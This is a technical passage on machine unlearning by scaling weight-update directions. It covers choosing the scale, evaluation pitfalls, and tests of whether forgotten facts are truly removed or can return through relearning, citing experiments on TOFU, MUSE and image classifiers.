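Subtracting the wrong starting weights, taken from a different pretrained checkpoint of the same network, reduced the scores to between 0.06 and 0.47. Treating the starting weights as zero worked nearly as well as using the correct ones, but required lowering the scale from 2.5 to 0.9 for the classifier-based versions and from 1.6 to 1.2 for the other version.

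### A scale of 64 on a language model

A small experiment applied Unmerge to Llama-3.2-3B and the largest TOFU forget set. At first the method failed, and the model lost its knowledge of the retained authors as fast as its knowledge of the forgotten ones. The forget and retain directions had an average overlap of about 0.9, where 1 is total overlap, as the similarity of TOFU's questions would suggest.

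Projecting out the 1,024 main retain directions before choosing the forget directions solved this, but the best result then needed a scale of 64. According to *Unmerge*, the remaining directions carry little of the original update, so the edit extrapolates along inputs that only the forget set uses. This is an extreme version of the projection example, in which closer inputs leave less of the update and so require a larger scale.

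| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Probability of the forget-set answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.6 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0.666 | 0.95 |
| RMU | 0.09 | 0.633 | 0.04 |
| Unmerge, scale 64 | 0.13 | 0.630 | 0.20 |
| *Retrained model* | *1* | *0.650* | *0.12* |

The two methods scored about the same, although RMU forgot too much and Unmerge slightly too little. Unmerge had a tuning advantage because its settings were chosen by comparison with the retrained model, while RMU ran at its defaults. The experiment covers one split and one random seed, and the paper gives results at only one scale.

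### Can a developer predict which requests will fail?

Unmerge computes a separability score before changing any weights. The score is the share of the variation in the forget inputs that the forget directions capture, multiplied by 1 minus the average overlap with the retain directions. For the tree classes in a network trained from scratch, the score is 0.44 × (1 − 0.61) = 0.17. For 2,500 random images from all classes, it is 0.07.

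The low score correctly predicts failure. Random images have no common feature that distinguishes them from the rest of the data. In a search over 60 settings, accuracy on the forget and retain sets fell together at every scale. For the pretrained network, matching the retrained model's accuracy on the forget images lowered retain accuracy by 13 points.

But the score doesn't reflect another kind of failure. When the network had to forget a random half of the tree images and keep the other half, the score was again 0.17. The edit lowered accuracy to 72 per cent on both halves, whereas the retrained model scored 71 on the forget half and 99.9 on the half to be kept. The edit had weakened the network's concept of a tree, although the request was to forget particular images. The drop on the kept tree images barely affected overall retain accuracy because they made up only 2.6 per cent of the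 retain set.

The score is also hard to compare between models. Class requests on Tiny ImageNet scored only 0.07 to 0.10 but still worked well with the right forget directions. Dividing by the score of a random subset of the same data would correct for such differences between data sets, but on Llama this ratio was about 3 for the directions that failed, higher than for the successful tree request. A low score is therefore a reason to test a request carefully, and a high score does not show that the request will succeed.

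### Different scales for different layers and weights

The overlap between forget and retain inputs varies with depth. In the ResNet-50 experiment, it was between 0.8 and 1.0 in the early layers and between 0.4 and 0.6 in the last block. Leaving the first 35 or 40 of the 53 convolutional layers unchanged preserved the forgetting and improved retain and test accuracy by 2 to 5 points. This scales the update by 0 in the early layers and by α in the others, which is a cruder version of DAMP's stage-by-stage rule.

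That pattern depends on what the developer wants to remove. *Unmerge* suggests that removing a colour or texture would mean changing earlier layers.

A developer can go further and scale the update to each weight separately. Zhang and colleagues describe one such method, PerTA, which rescales task vectors using gradients or the diagonal of the Fisher matrix to prevent over-forgetting. The diagonal contains one number per weight, an estimate of how sharply the loss curves when only that weight changes.

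Changing an update's direction can reduce the damage it does without reducing forgetting. Suppose an update changes two weights by 1 each. The forget loss has slopes of 2 and 1 along them, and the retain loss has curvatures of 8 and 1 and no slope. At scale 1, the update produces 3 units of forgetting and ½(8 + 1) = 4.5 units of damage. Multiplying the first change by 0.5 and the second by 2 still gives 3 units of forgetting, but the damage falls to ½(2 + 4) = 3. These multipliers do the least damage for this amount of forgetting if the weights do not interact, as a diagonal estimate assumes. SAGE's directions instead combine all the weights that act on the same inputs.

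A 28-layer model with five possible multipliers per layer has about 4 × 10¹⁹ combinations, too many to evaluate, so a developer has to set the multipliers by a rule based on depth or on retain data. If their proportions stay fixed, the rescaled vector is a new direction, and one number still scales it. If the proportions change with the strength of forgetting, the models lie on a curve, and the straight-line predictions of damage no longer apply.

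After a developer edits a trained direction, scale 1 also no longer gives the model that the unlearning run produced. The developer can't use it as a reference point and has to evaluate it again like any other scale.

### Several requests at once

A developer with several deletion requests may want to add their unlearning directions together. For two directions d₁ and d₂ and a retain loss with no slope, the second-order damage of the sum is

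½d₁ᵀH_r d₁ + ½d₂ᵀH_r d₂ + d₁ᵀH_r d₂.

The first two terms are the damage that each update would cause alone. The third is large and positive when both updates harm the same retained knowledge. Ten updates that each cause damage D would cause 10D in total if their effects were unrelated, and 100D if their effects were identical. To keep the total at D, the developer would have to reduce the common scale to 0.32 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. A scale chosen for one request is therefore too large when many updates are added together.

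Shrinking each vector along the main retain directions should reduce the interaction, because the updates are most likely to do the same harm along those directions. SAGE and Unmerge can both reuse their retain data for this. But these data describe the inputs to the unedited network, and each accepted edit changes the inputs that later layers receive. *Unmerge* leaves repeated requests to future work.

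The vectors can interfere on the forget side too. Two vectors for similar people may both contain what the model learned about answering questions in that format, so applying both edits subtracts this shared part twice. If each edit alone exactly cancels a layer's response to a shared feature, applying both would reverse that response.

Pooling the forget sets and solving for one vector avoids the double subtraction. The Unmerge experiments pooled classes this way, removing five from CIFAR-100 or ten from Tiny ImageNet as a single request. But when requests arrive months apart, pooling requires the developer to keep the earlier forget sets, or at least statistics computed from them, after promising to delete the data.

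## Running the sweep and choosing the scale

Testing a new scale takes so little compute that a developer can try dozens. But the more they try, the more likely they are to pick one that scored well by luck. They can guard against this by deciding how to choose before they see any results, and by holding back some questions for a final test.

### The procedure

1. Choose the forget metrics, a target for each, and the lowest acceptable utility.
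2. Divide the test questions into a validation part for choosing the scale and a held-out part for reporting the result.
3. Evaluate scale 0, then keep doubling from a small scale until utility drops below the limit.
4. Add scales where the scores change fastest. If the best scale is the largest or smallest one tested, extend the range.
5. Apply the rule from step 1 to the validation scores and choose one scale.
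6. Evaluate that model once on the held-out questions.
7. Repeat everything with several random seeds, including the training run that produced the direction.

The developer can easily catch mistakes in the sweep by checking it against two models they already have. The scores at scale 0 must match the original model's. The scores at scale 1 must match the unlearned model's or, with plain reversal, the scores at scale −1 must match the memorizing model's.

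Rounding can also distort a sweep. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, rounding removes any change smaller than about 0.2 per cent of a weight, so much of the update may be lost at small scales. It is safer to store the direction in 32-bit precision and compute every model from the original weights, not from the previous model in the sweep.

One forget metric is rarely enough. In *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They then used gradient ascent to make it worse at counting and probability, geometry, and number theory. Afterward it solved 22 of 150 problems in these subjects, down from 45. Yet the correct final answers became about 2.7 times as likely per token, while the worked solutions leading to them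 became less likely. A developer who tracked only the probability of the final answer would have concluded that unlearning had backfired.

### Where to place the scales

An evenly spaced grid wastes evaluations because the useful scale varies widely, from about 0.3 in Liu's speech experiment to 64 for Unmerge on Llama, and most of the change may happen within a narrow range. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji, 2026) handles both problems with an adaptive search on a logarithmic scale.

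Their own method scales a change to the model's activations, not to its weights. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large set, and select the features that respond to the authors to be forgotten. Whenever the model runs, they subtract α times the contribution of those features from the layer's activations. Their values of α therefore can't be compared with weight scales. But the search needs only a number that controls the strength of forgetting, so it works for a weight update too:

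1. Evaluate one scale that leaves the model almost unchanged and one that badly damages it.
2. Look at each pair of neighbouring scales. Give priority to pairs whose forget-set answer probabilities span part of the range from 0.05 to 0.70, and among these take the pair with the largest gap in probability.
3. Evaluate the geometric mean of the two scales, √(α₁α₂), which is their midpoint on a logarithmic scale.
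4. Repeat until the budget runs out or no large gap remains.

Suppose a developer applies the search to MOX's verbatim memorization results on MUSE News, without the priority range, and starts at scales 0.5 and 8. The next scale is √(0.5 × 8) = 2, where the score is 18.2. The score differs by 18.3 points between scales 0.5 and 2 and by 17.4 points between scales 2 and 8, so the search tries scale 1 and then scale 4. The largest remaining gap in score is between scales 2 and 4, so the sixth scale is 2.83.

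Verbatim memorization changes by only 0.4 points between scales 4 and 8, so a search on that metric alone would add no scales there. But privacy leakage rises from −19.8 to 35.8 over the same interval, passing through its target of zero. The developer therefore has to run the search on every metric that affects the decision.

Zehavi and colleagues use a faster search when tuning their method's other settings. They test scales of 0, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, then use up to eight more evaluations to narrow the interval around the best result. This finds the best scale only if the score has a single peak. The binary search in the retention rule similarly relies on the retain score falling steadily. A coarse grid over the whole range shows whether either assumption is reasonable.

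### Seeds and held-out questions

Zehavi and colleagues repeat their experiment with five seeds, fine-tuning a new original model and a new retrained model for each. The same α can produce different amounts of forgetting in different runs, so they average retain scores at fixed forget-set probabilities rather than at fixed values of α. To do this, they interpolate each run's trade-off curve onto a common grid of forget-set probabilities.

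The grid covers only the range that all five runs reached. A run that never forgets much therefore shortens the average curve rather than lowering it, so the number of runs that reached the target is also worth reporting. The interpolation also requires each forget-set probability to occur only once per curve, which fails if forgetting reverses at larger scales.

Repeated runs with different seeds show how reliable a method is, but each seed produces a different direction, which may have its own best scale. The scale for the released model should therefore come from a sweep along the direction used in that model.

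Results can depend heavily on the seed, as the work by Zhou and colleagues shows. Their method, MAST, applies gradient ascent to only some of the attention weights. It reduced the number of solved forget problems from 45 to 37, with no newly solved problems. If losses and gains were equally likely, the probability of eight changes in the same direction would be 2 × 0.5⁸ = 0.0078. But three seeds gave 37, 37 and 41 solved problems. For the seed that gave 41, a net loss of four, the same test cannot give a p-value below 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125.

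They also resampled the questions 10,000 times and estimated a drop of between 2.0 and 9.3 percentage points, but this range doesn't capture differences between training runs. The selected setting appears in a sweep scored on the same 150 questions, and the p-value isn't adjusted for choosing among settings.

The size of this bias depends on the noise and the number of scales. If the scales are equally good and their scores have independent errors, the best of five scores will be about 1.2 standard errors too high on average, and the best of twenty about 1.9. For an accuracy near 30 per cent on 150 questions, one standard error is 3.7 percentage points. Neighbouring scales give similar models with correlated errors, so the bias in a real sweep is smaller, but the chosen scale's score is still too high on average.

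Zehavi and colleagues reduce the problem by using different metrics to select and to report. To select, they average the probability of the right answers on the retain and holdout sets, then subtract the probability on the forget set. They report measures such as model utility and ROUGE. Both stages use questions from TOFU's forget set, so some of the luck in selection may carry over to the reported results.

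A developer can also split the questions about each person, using some to choose the scale and the rest to report results. All the facts in the forget set still go into computing the direction, because the model should forget every one of them. Splitting the questions makes each score noisier, and TOFU's forget quality can no longer be compared with published values.

### A worked choice

The MOX scores for Llama-2-7B on MUSE News show how much the choice of scale depends on the aim. The retrained model scored 33.1 for knowledge memorization, 20.8 for verbatim memorization and 0 for privacy leakage. Huang and colleagues tested only five scales, but linear interpolation between them gives an estimate of the scale at which MOX matches each score.

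- Knowledge memorization falls from 38.6 at scale 0.5 to 29.4 at scale 1. It reaches 33.1 at 0.5 + 0.5 × (38.6 − 33.1)/(38.6 − 29.4) = 0.80.
- Verbatim memorization falls from 27.7 at scale 1 to 18.2 at scale 2. It reaches 20.8 at 1 + (27.7 − 20.8)/(27.7 − 18.2) = 1.73.
- Privacy leakage rises from −19.8 at scale 4 to 35.8 at scale 8. It reaches 0 at 4 + 4 × 19.8/(19.8 + 35.8) = 5.42.

No single scale matches the retrained model on all three measures, and this holds without assuming that the scores follow straight lines between the points. If each score only rises or only falls as the scale increases, the three matches must lie between 0.5 and 1, between 1 and 2, and between 4 and 8.

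The table gives the interpolated scores under several rules. The original model's utility was 55.2.

| Rule | Scale | Knowledge memorization | Verbatim memorization | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the retrained model's knowledge memorization | 0.80 | 33.1 | 31.2 | −72.6 | 55.8 |
| Match its verbatim memorization | 1.73 | 22.4 | 20.8 | −39.3 | 55.3 |
| Match its privacy leakage | 5.42 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 53.0 |
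| Keep 95 per cent of the original utility | 5.82 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 52.4 |
| Reach the lowest memorization tested | 8 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 35.8 | 49.5 |

A developer who wants to imitate retraining must decide which behaviour matters most. If a publisher objects that the model reproduces its articles, verbatim memorization is the closest measure, and a scale of about 1.7 is enough. If the concern is that an outsider could tell that the articles were in the training data, the scale should be about 5.4. At that scale, the model reproduces far less of the text than a retrained model would.

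Averaging the three distances from the retrained model would hide this decision. If each distance is divided by the original model's distance, the average is 0.30 at scale 1, 0.27 at scale 2 and 0.58 at scale 4. Scale 2 has the lowest average of the five tested scales, but its privacy leakage is still −32.

Choosing the scale that suppresses the output most is a poor rule by itself, because it usually selects the largest scale tested. Going from scale 4 to scale 8 lowers verbatim memorization by only 0.4 points but lowers utility by 5.4. The developer could instead choose the smallest scale at which doubling lowers memorization by less than one point, which is scale 4 here.

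The chosen scale depends heavily on where the developer sets the utility floor. A floor of 99 per cent of the original utility gives a scale of 4.2, 95 per cent gives 5.8, and 90 per cent gives 7.9. Over that range, privacy leakage rises from about −17 to 34. A developer who set the floor after seeing these results could justify almost any scale above 4.

These scales are only estimates. Huang and colleagues report a single value at each scale, with no range over repeated runs, so the second decimal place means little. A developer should build and evaluate the model at the estimated scale before relying on it.

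### Other ways to control the strength

Developers can also make forgetting stronger or weaker by changing the length of the training run, the learning rate, or a correction applied while the model runs.

| Control | Cost of trying a new strength | What the developer has to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Weight scale | One multiplication and addition per weight | One model |
| Training length | More training, unless a checkpoint exists | One model |
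| Learning rate | A new training run | One model |
| Activation filter | Changing one number | The model, the autoencoder's encoder and the selected features |
| Logit offset | Changing one number | Three models |

Each of the five strengths also needs an evaluation, which often takes longer than the change itself.

Training length is a coarse control when forgetting happens quickly. Zehavi and colleagues used checkpoints to vary the strength of gradient difference and RMU. At their chosen learning rate, gradient difference wiped out the forget-set answers within the first epoch. Every end-of-epoch checkpoint had already collapsed, so they had to save one every 20 steps, about 40 in all. At two bytes per weight, 40 checkpoints of a model with 1.5 billion weights take up about 120 gigabytes, whereas a sweep along one direction requires storing only the original weights and the direction.

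Longer training doesn't always reduce retain utility further. They found that under both methods it could fall and then recover late in the run, so they extended their search to runs of 10 to 30 epochs. Stopping at the first drop would miss the recovery.

Checkpoints can include models that scaling cannot produce, such as Wang and colleagues' two-epoch model, although interpolation beat early stopping in Pandey's test. A developer can save a few checkpoints and sweep the scale for each.

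Changing the learning rate can have a much more abrupt effect. Zhou and colleagues ran gradient ascent for 50 steps at several learning rates, first on all the weights and then only on the 96 attention matrices that MAST selected. The table shows how many problems the model solved out of the 150 in the forget set and out of 200 from other areas of competition mathematics.

| Learning rate | Forget, all weights | Retain, all weights | Forget, selected weights | Retain, selected weights |
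|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 45 | 77 | 45 | 77 |
| 0.000003 | 42 | 80 | 41 | 79 |
| 0.000005 | 22 | 56 | 37 | 76 |
| 0.000007 | 0 | 7 | 37 | 78 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 71 |
| 0.000015 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 12 |

When gradient ascent changed all the weights, slightly more than doubling the learning rate took the model from almost no forgetting to collapse. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the full update has no clean operating point. But at the same learning rate of 0.000005, the full update had a length of 0.747 and the selected one 0.211, so scaling the full update by 0.28 would have made their lengths equal. Scaling would also have produced models that solve between 22 and 42 problems, without another training run. Zhou and colleagues did not test scaling, so their conclusion applies only to the learning rates they tried.

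A logit offset leaves the large model's weights unchanged. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, took two copies of Llama-2-7B-chat, unlearned with one of them, and used the difference between their logits to correct Llama-2-13B-chat. The method, δ-Unlearning, computes

logits = l_large + α(l_unlearned − l_small),

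where l_small comes from the unchanged small copy. If unlearning makes a token ten times less likely in the small model, the correction divides that token's probability in the large model by 10 at α = 1 and by 100 at α = 2, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

They trained with α = 1 and then varied it from 0.2 to 5. When asked for a fictitious author's genre, the model correctly answered geology at 0.2 and 0.5. At 1 it fluently but incorrectly answered mythology, at 2 its answer was garbled, and at 5 it was nonsense. At α = 5, ROUGE-L on the forget set was below 10, compared with 38.9 for a retrained model, and performance on all the other sets was also poor.

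MOX kept most of its utility at scale 4. This doesn't show that weights are easier to extrapolate than logits, because MOX reverses a memorizing run, while δ-Unlearning used gradient ascent in that test and had already reached strength 1 in training. In practice, a logit offset can work without access to the large model's weights, but it needs all the logits, and running three models makes every answer slower.

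The same experiments show that other strength controls have the problem found in the MOX results. For each unlearning method, the developers adjusted the learning rate until forget-set ROUGE-L was close to the retrained model's 38.9. The average probability of the forget-set answers then ranged from 2.1 to 92.5 per cent across methods, compared with 15.2 per cent for the retrained model. The highest value came from training the model to respond that it didn't have the information, which changed its output without making the old answers much less likely.

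### Comparing whole curves

Comparing methods at a single scale can favour whichever method suits that scale. A trade-off curve shows how much forgetting a method can achieve at each level of utility. If one method's curve is above another's throughout, that method is better for any utility limit, but if the curves cross, the choice depends on the limit.

The area under the curve reduces this comparison to one number. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) use it in *RULE* to evaluate a method that trains a model by reinforcement learning to refuse questions about the forget set. They plot 1 minus the forget score against the retain score for the model at different training steps. They discard every point below a minimum retain score, which they vary from 0.4 to 0.7, and compute the area from the rest. They consider a model with a retain score below 0.4 to have collapsed, so its forgetting should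 not count.

A simple example shows why the floor matters.

| Retain score | Forgetting, method A | Forgetting, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

With a floor of 0.5, the areas are 0.19 for A and 0.20 for B. With a floor of 0.7, they are 0.07 and 0.06, so the ranking reverses. B's advantage at the lower floor came from models that had lost much of what they should keep.

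RULE had the largest area at every floor that Zhang and colleagues tried, while the areas for gradient ascent and SimNPO fell to zero at floors of 0.6 and above. The zeros are surprising because the two methods had retain scores of 79.8 and 76.5 out of 100 in the main results for Llama-3-8B, well above the 0.6 floor. The curves may come from different runs, but an area is also zero when only one point is above the floor, because a single point has no width. An area of zero therefore doesn't prove that a method has no usable model.

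The areas are easier to interpret if each method has enough points above the floor and all the areas cover the same range of retain scores. For methods that produce weight updates, scaling the update can supply the extra points with little compute.

Zehavi and colleagues could have used scaling this way. Their plots of several metrics show whole curves for the methods that edit activations, but only one selected point each for gradient difference and RMU. Interpolating between the original weights and the weights at those points would have given these two methods curves as well. The tuning budgets were closer to equal, with 25 trials for each activation method and 20 for each of the other two.

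Using the area also assumes that more forgetting is always better. This suits RULE, which aims to make the model refuse, but not a developer who wants to imitate retraining. That developer should measure forgetting as closeness to the retrained model, so that over-forgetting lowers the curve. A developer with a fixed utility limit doesn't need the area and can use the amount of forgetting at that limit instead.

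### Warning signs

Forget quality should rise to one peak and then fall as the scale increases. Several peaks suggest noise, especially when the test has few questions. Memorization scores should keep falling, so a later increase needs an explanation. When Huang and colleagues applied MOX to Phi-1.5 on TOFU, ROUGE-L on the forget set fell from 0.43 at scale 2 to 0.31 at scale 4, then rose to 0.34 at scale 8. The retrained model scored 0.43, so the closest ROUGE-L match was near scale 2, although forget quality was highest at scale 4.

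Low memorization can also mean that the model has stopped writing coherent text. Zhang and colleagues had an automatic evaluator rate Llama-3-8B's answers to questions about the forgotten people. Gradient ascent lowered readability from 94.0 to 45.8 out of 100, while the retain score, measured on related questions that the model should still answer, fell only from 87.6 to 79.8. Someone checking only the retain score could easily miss that answers about the forget set had become hard to read. Zhang and colleagues add that strange answers could reveal to an attacker what the developer removed. Reading a sample of forget-set answers at each scale is a quick way to catch incoherent text.

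An automatic check can reject models that have collapsed. When choosing checkpoints for gradient difference and RMU, Zehavi and colleagues treat a model as collapsed if its forget-set probability is less than a tenth of a threshold computed from the retrained model. The same check would work for choosing a scale, but only when the aim is to imitate retraining.

A sweep should include a separate score for the skills most similar to the forget set, because a stable average can hide a large loss. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, gradient ascent on all the weights at a learning rate of 0.000005 lowered MMLU accuracy only from 38.1 to 37.6 per cent. But the model solved 172 of 256 school mathematics problems, down from 188, and 56 of 200 other competition problems, down from 77. MMLU was a poor test of damage to mathematics because the original model scored only 13 points above chance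 on it.

Finally, a published scale may work well partly because of the questions it was tested on. Huang and colleagues use a scale of 4 by default, and 4 also gave the highest forget quality of the five scales they report on TOFU, for both Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5. Getting the same result with two models is some evidence that the choice is not just luck, but both were tested on the same benchmark. A developer who adopts that scale for another forget set should treat it as the first point in a new sweep.

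## Testing whether the knowledge is gone

The forget scores in a sweep measure a model's answers. A low score can mean that the weights no longer encode the facts the model was meant to forget, or only that later layers keep the model from stating them. If the knowledge is only suppressed, further training or compression can bring it back.

### Models with the knowledge hidden on purpose

*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) builds models that certainly still contain the forgotten facts. Kaleem taught GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base the birth cities of 108 invented people, then used NPO with a retain term to remove 48 of those facts. In the suppressed models, NPO training could change only the last layer or the last quarter of the network. The earlier layers were frozen, so they produce the same activations as before and still encode all the cities.

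In this construction, the update d is zero for every frozen weight, so θ₀ + αd has the same lower layers at every α. Increasing α can push the forget score down to zero, but it can't remove what those layers encode. Most unlearning updates change every layer, so scaling them up might remove more, but the forget score alone would not be enough to tell whether it had.

Kaleem compared the suppressed models with never-taught ones, which trained on the same data without the 48 people. To separate forgetting from general damage, every unlearned model first had to enter a fixed band:

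- It chooses the right city, out of 12, for at most 15 per cent of the forget questions.
- It keeps at least 80 per cent of the original accuracy on the retain questions.
- Its perplexity on generic sentences is at most 1.2 times the original.

Kaleem used the earliest checkpoint that met all three conditions. For each direction in a sweep, a developer can likewise take the smallest scale inside the band, though some directions may have none. In Kaleem's runs, gradient difference never entered the band on either model, and NPO on Qwen3 mostly needed a looser perplexity limit of 1.35, which Kaleem set after the first attempt.

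Inside the band, the suppressed models' answers were almost indistinguishable from those of the never-taught models. Kaleem then tried three tests for knowledge that the answers might not reveal. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the city from the network's activations. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to activations from earlier layers, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. The relearning gain is the rise in accuracy on half of the forgotten people after further training on the other half.

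The table gives AUCs for Qwen3. Here the AUC is the chance that a random forgotten person scores higher in the unlearned model than in a never-taught one, so 0.5 means the test finds no difference.

| Test | Suppressed models | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, highest value in the middle layers | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
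| Relearning gain | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

All three tests detect the hidden facts in the suppressed models, but their results conflict for ordinary unlearning. The probe detects no trace of the cities in the RMU model, yet that model relearns them faster than the original model does. The evidence against NPO is weaker. Some of NPO's gain could be noise, because the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.06 with 48 people in each group, and Kaleem measured relearning on only one never-taught model.

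A simpler measurement, the log-probability of the right city, identified every unlearned model. The never-taught Qwen3 model's average was −11.4. The NPO models' averages were 23 to 46 lower, and a difference of 23 makes the city about ten billion times less likely. Never having learned where someone was born would not explain such a low probability for the right city. Some of the drop was general damage, since NPO also lowered the log-probability by 10 to 15 for people whom no model had been taught about.

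This is over-forgetting, and like positive privacy leakage, it can be detected from the outputs. A developer with a retrained model can add the comparison to a sweep with almost no extra work. Raising the scale to suppress the answers further will usually widen this gap. Kaleem's models are very small and each fact is a single token, so the gaps may differ in size in larger models.

### Forgotten images return without being shown

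Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied relearning in image classifiers, where retraining a model for comparison takes little compute. They made a ResNet-18 forget 500 of CIFAR-10's airplane images. They chose atypical images because a retrained model recognizes typical airplanes whether or not it was trained on those particular pictures.

After unlearning, accuracy on the forget images was around 50 per cent, close to the retrained model's. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the unlearned models a little further on the retain set alone. For several methods, accuracy on the forget images rose to nearly 100 per cent. The retrained model stayed at about 50 per cent, so general improvement at recognizing airplanes can't explain the recovery. The unlearned weights must still have contained information about the forgotten images.

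Two properties of the weights predicted which methods would resist reversal. One was the Euclidean distance between the original and unlearned weights. Methods that had moved the weights only a little were the easiest to reverse. The other was linear connectivity. Two models are linearly connected if the loss stays low on the straight line between their weights. The most vulnerable unlearned models were linearly connected to the original, whereas a barrier of high loss separated the original from the retrained model.

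Siddiqui and colleagues tested both ideas by designing new methods. One adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retain set, and another directly rewards distance from the original weights. Both resisted relearning much better than existing methods. A third method created a barrier but moved the weights less, and it resisted relearning less than the other two, so the researchers consider distance the more reliable predictor of resistance. The most resistant models also had the lowest test accuracy.

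### A larger scale adds distance but probably no barrier

The distance between the original model and θ₀ + αd is α times the length of d. Doubling α therefore doubles the distance, which should help, going by the first predictor.

Scaling the update probably doesn't create a loss barrier between the original and unlearned models. The models between θ₀ and θ₀ + αd are the models at smaller scales, so a sweep over scales already tests linear connectivity. If there were a barrier, utility would fall and then recover at a larger scale. Huang and colleagues' MOX sweep on MUSE News showed no such dip and recovery. If the retain loss curves upwards along the line, as in the second-order approximation, its highest value on any segment is at one of the ends, so no barrier can form.

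The distance that scaling adds may also protect less than the distance in Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments. They trained their distant models on the retain set while or after moving them away from the original model, so those models already had a low retain loss. Scaling up usually raises the retain loss, and further training on retain data then pushes the weights back towards the original.

A simple case gives an idea of how much longer a larger scale would keep the forgotten knowledge from returning. Suppose the retain loss is quadratic with its minimum at scale 0, d points along one of its main directions of curvature, and each training step removes 1 per cent of the remaining displacement. Suppose also that the knowledge returns once the scale falls below 0.5.

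| Starting scale | Training steps before the knowledge returns |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69 |
| 2 | 138 |
| 4 | 207 |

Each doubling of the scale adds 69 steps but quadruples the initial damage to the retain set. The retain curvature along d matters much more than the scale. If it is zero, training on retain data does not push the weights back, at least to second order. A direction that does little damage when scaled up should therefore also resist this kind of relearning.

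### Which weights the update changes

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distance Is Not Enough* that resistance to further training depends on which weights change. In a linear layer, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the activation of its input. If that input is active on forget text but inactive on retain text, training on retain data barely changes the weight, so an edit to that weight survives.

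Their score, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), measures how well an update targets such weights. For each weight W, with average input activity x_f on forget text and x_r on retain text, they compute

F = |W| · x_f/x_r and R = |W| · x_r/x_f.

F is large for weights that matter more to the forget set, and R for weights that matter more to the retain set. Let D be the list of squared weight changes. The score is

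FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. Suppose a layer has two weights of size 1. The first has activities of 3 on forget text and 1 on retain text, and the second has the reverse, so F is (3, 1/3) and R is (1/3, 3). An update that changes only the first weight scores 0.99 − 0.11 = 0.88. An update that changes both equally has the same cosine with F as with R, and scores 0.

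Multiplying the whole update by α multiplies every entry of D by α², which doesn't change D's direction. F and R come from the original model, so they don't change either, and both cosines stay the same. FRAG therefore gives the same score to every model on the line except the original. Scales 1 and −1 get the same score because squaring removes the sign, so FRAG can't distinguish a forgetting model from one that memorized the forget set. A developer could use it to compare directions but not to choose a scale.

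The table gives averages for Llama-3.2-1B over TOFU's three forget sets. The last column is the average rise in extraction strength on the forget set after further training on retain data, forget data or both. Selective pruning and Chen and colleagues' own method, forget-retain pruning (FRP), set chosen weights to zero.

| Method | Distance from the original | FRAG × 100 | Rise in extraction strength |
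|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.88 | 0.002 | 0.193 |
| Gradient difference | 0.57 | 0.003 | 0.198 |
| NPO | 0.75 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| RMU | 0.77 | 0.004 | 0.420 |
| Selective pruning | 120.6 | 0.393 | 0.079 |
| FRP | 111.5 | 3.159 | 0.029 |
| *Retrained model* | | | 0.008 |

Selective pruning moves the weights slightly further than FRP, but more of the knowledge comes back, which supports the view that distance predicts recovery poorly. Across 30 models that kept reasonable utility, the rank correlation with recovery was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. Without the FRP models, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10, so FRAG's advantage over distance doesn't depend on including the method built on the same idea.

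Random noise also shows why distance is a weak measure. Chen and colleagues added noise of two sizes to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the larger one moved the weights about as far as FRP did. The noise lowered the model's accuracy on WMDP's cyber questions only from 58.3 to 56.2 per cent. Accuracy did not rise after further training, but this is little evidence of robustness because there was almost nothing to recover. Both noisy models received the same low FRAG score, as they should, since the two updates differ only in size.

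FRAG is much less informative about the updates that a developer would normally scale. The first four methods in the table change nearly all the weights, and FRAG ranks them in exactly the wrong order. RMU has the highest score of the four and recovers the most, while NPO has the lowest and recovers the least. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the score separates selective from diffuse updates far better than it ranks diffuse ones.

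NPO's update would need to be scaled by about 150 to move the weights as far as FRP does, and few models would still be usable after that. FRP also hurts model utility, which is 0.38 before the further training, compared with 0.60 for the retrained model.

The theorems in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) imply that an update is easiest to undo when it is concentrated in the directions in which activations vary most. Scaling the update also preserves this concentration.

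### How long relearning takes

If an unlearned model's accuracy is measured only once after further training, the result depends on when the evaluator stops training. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, measure the whole course of relearning. They train the unlearned model on the forget set, record its error at every step, and subtract from each error the lowest that such training can reach. The sum of these differences is the relearning convergence delay. If the excess error at successive steps is 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, the delay is 1.3.

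For a convex loss and gradient descent with a suitable step size, they prove that the delay is at most

(λ_max/λ_min) · (L − L*),

where L is the unlearned model's loss on the forget set, L* is the lowest possible loss, and λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest curvatures of the forget loss. The ratio of curvatures is high when some directions are much flatter than others, which slows gradient descent.

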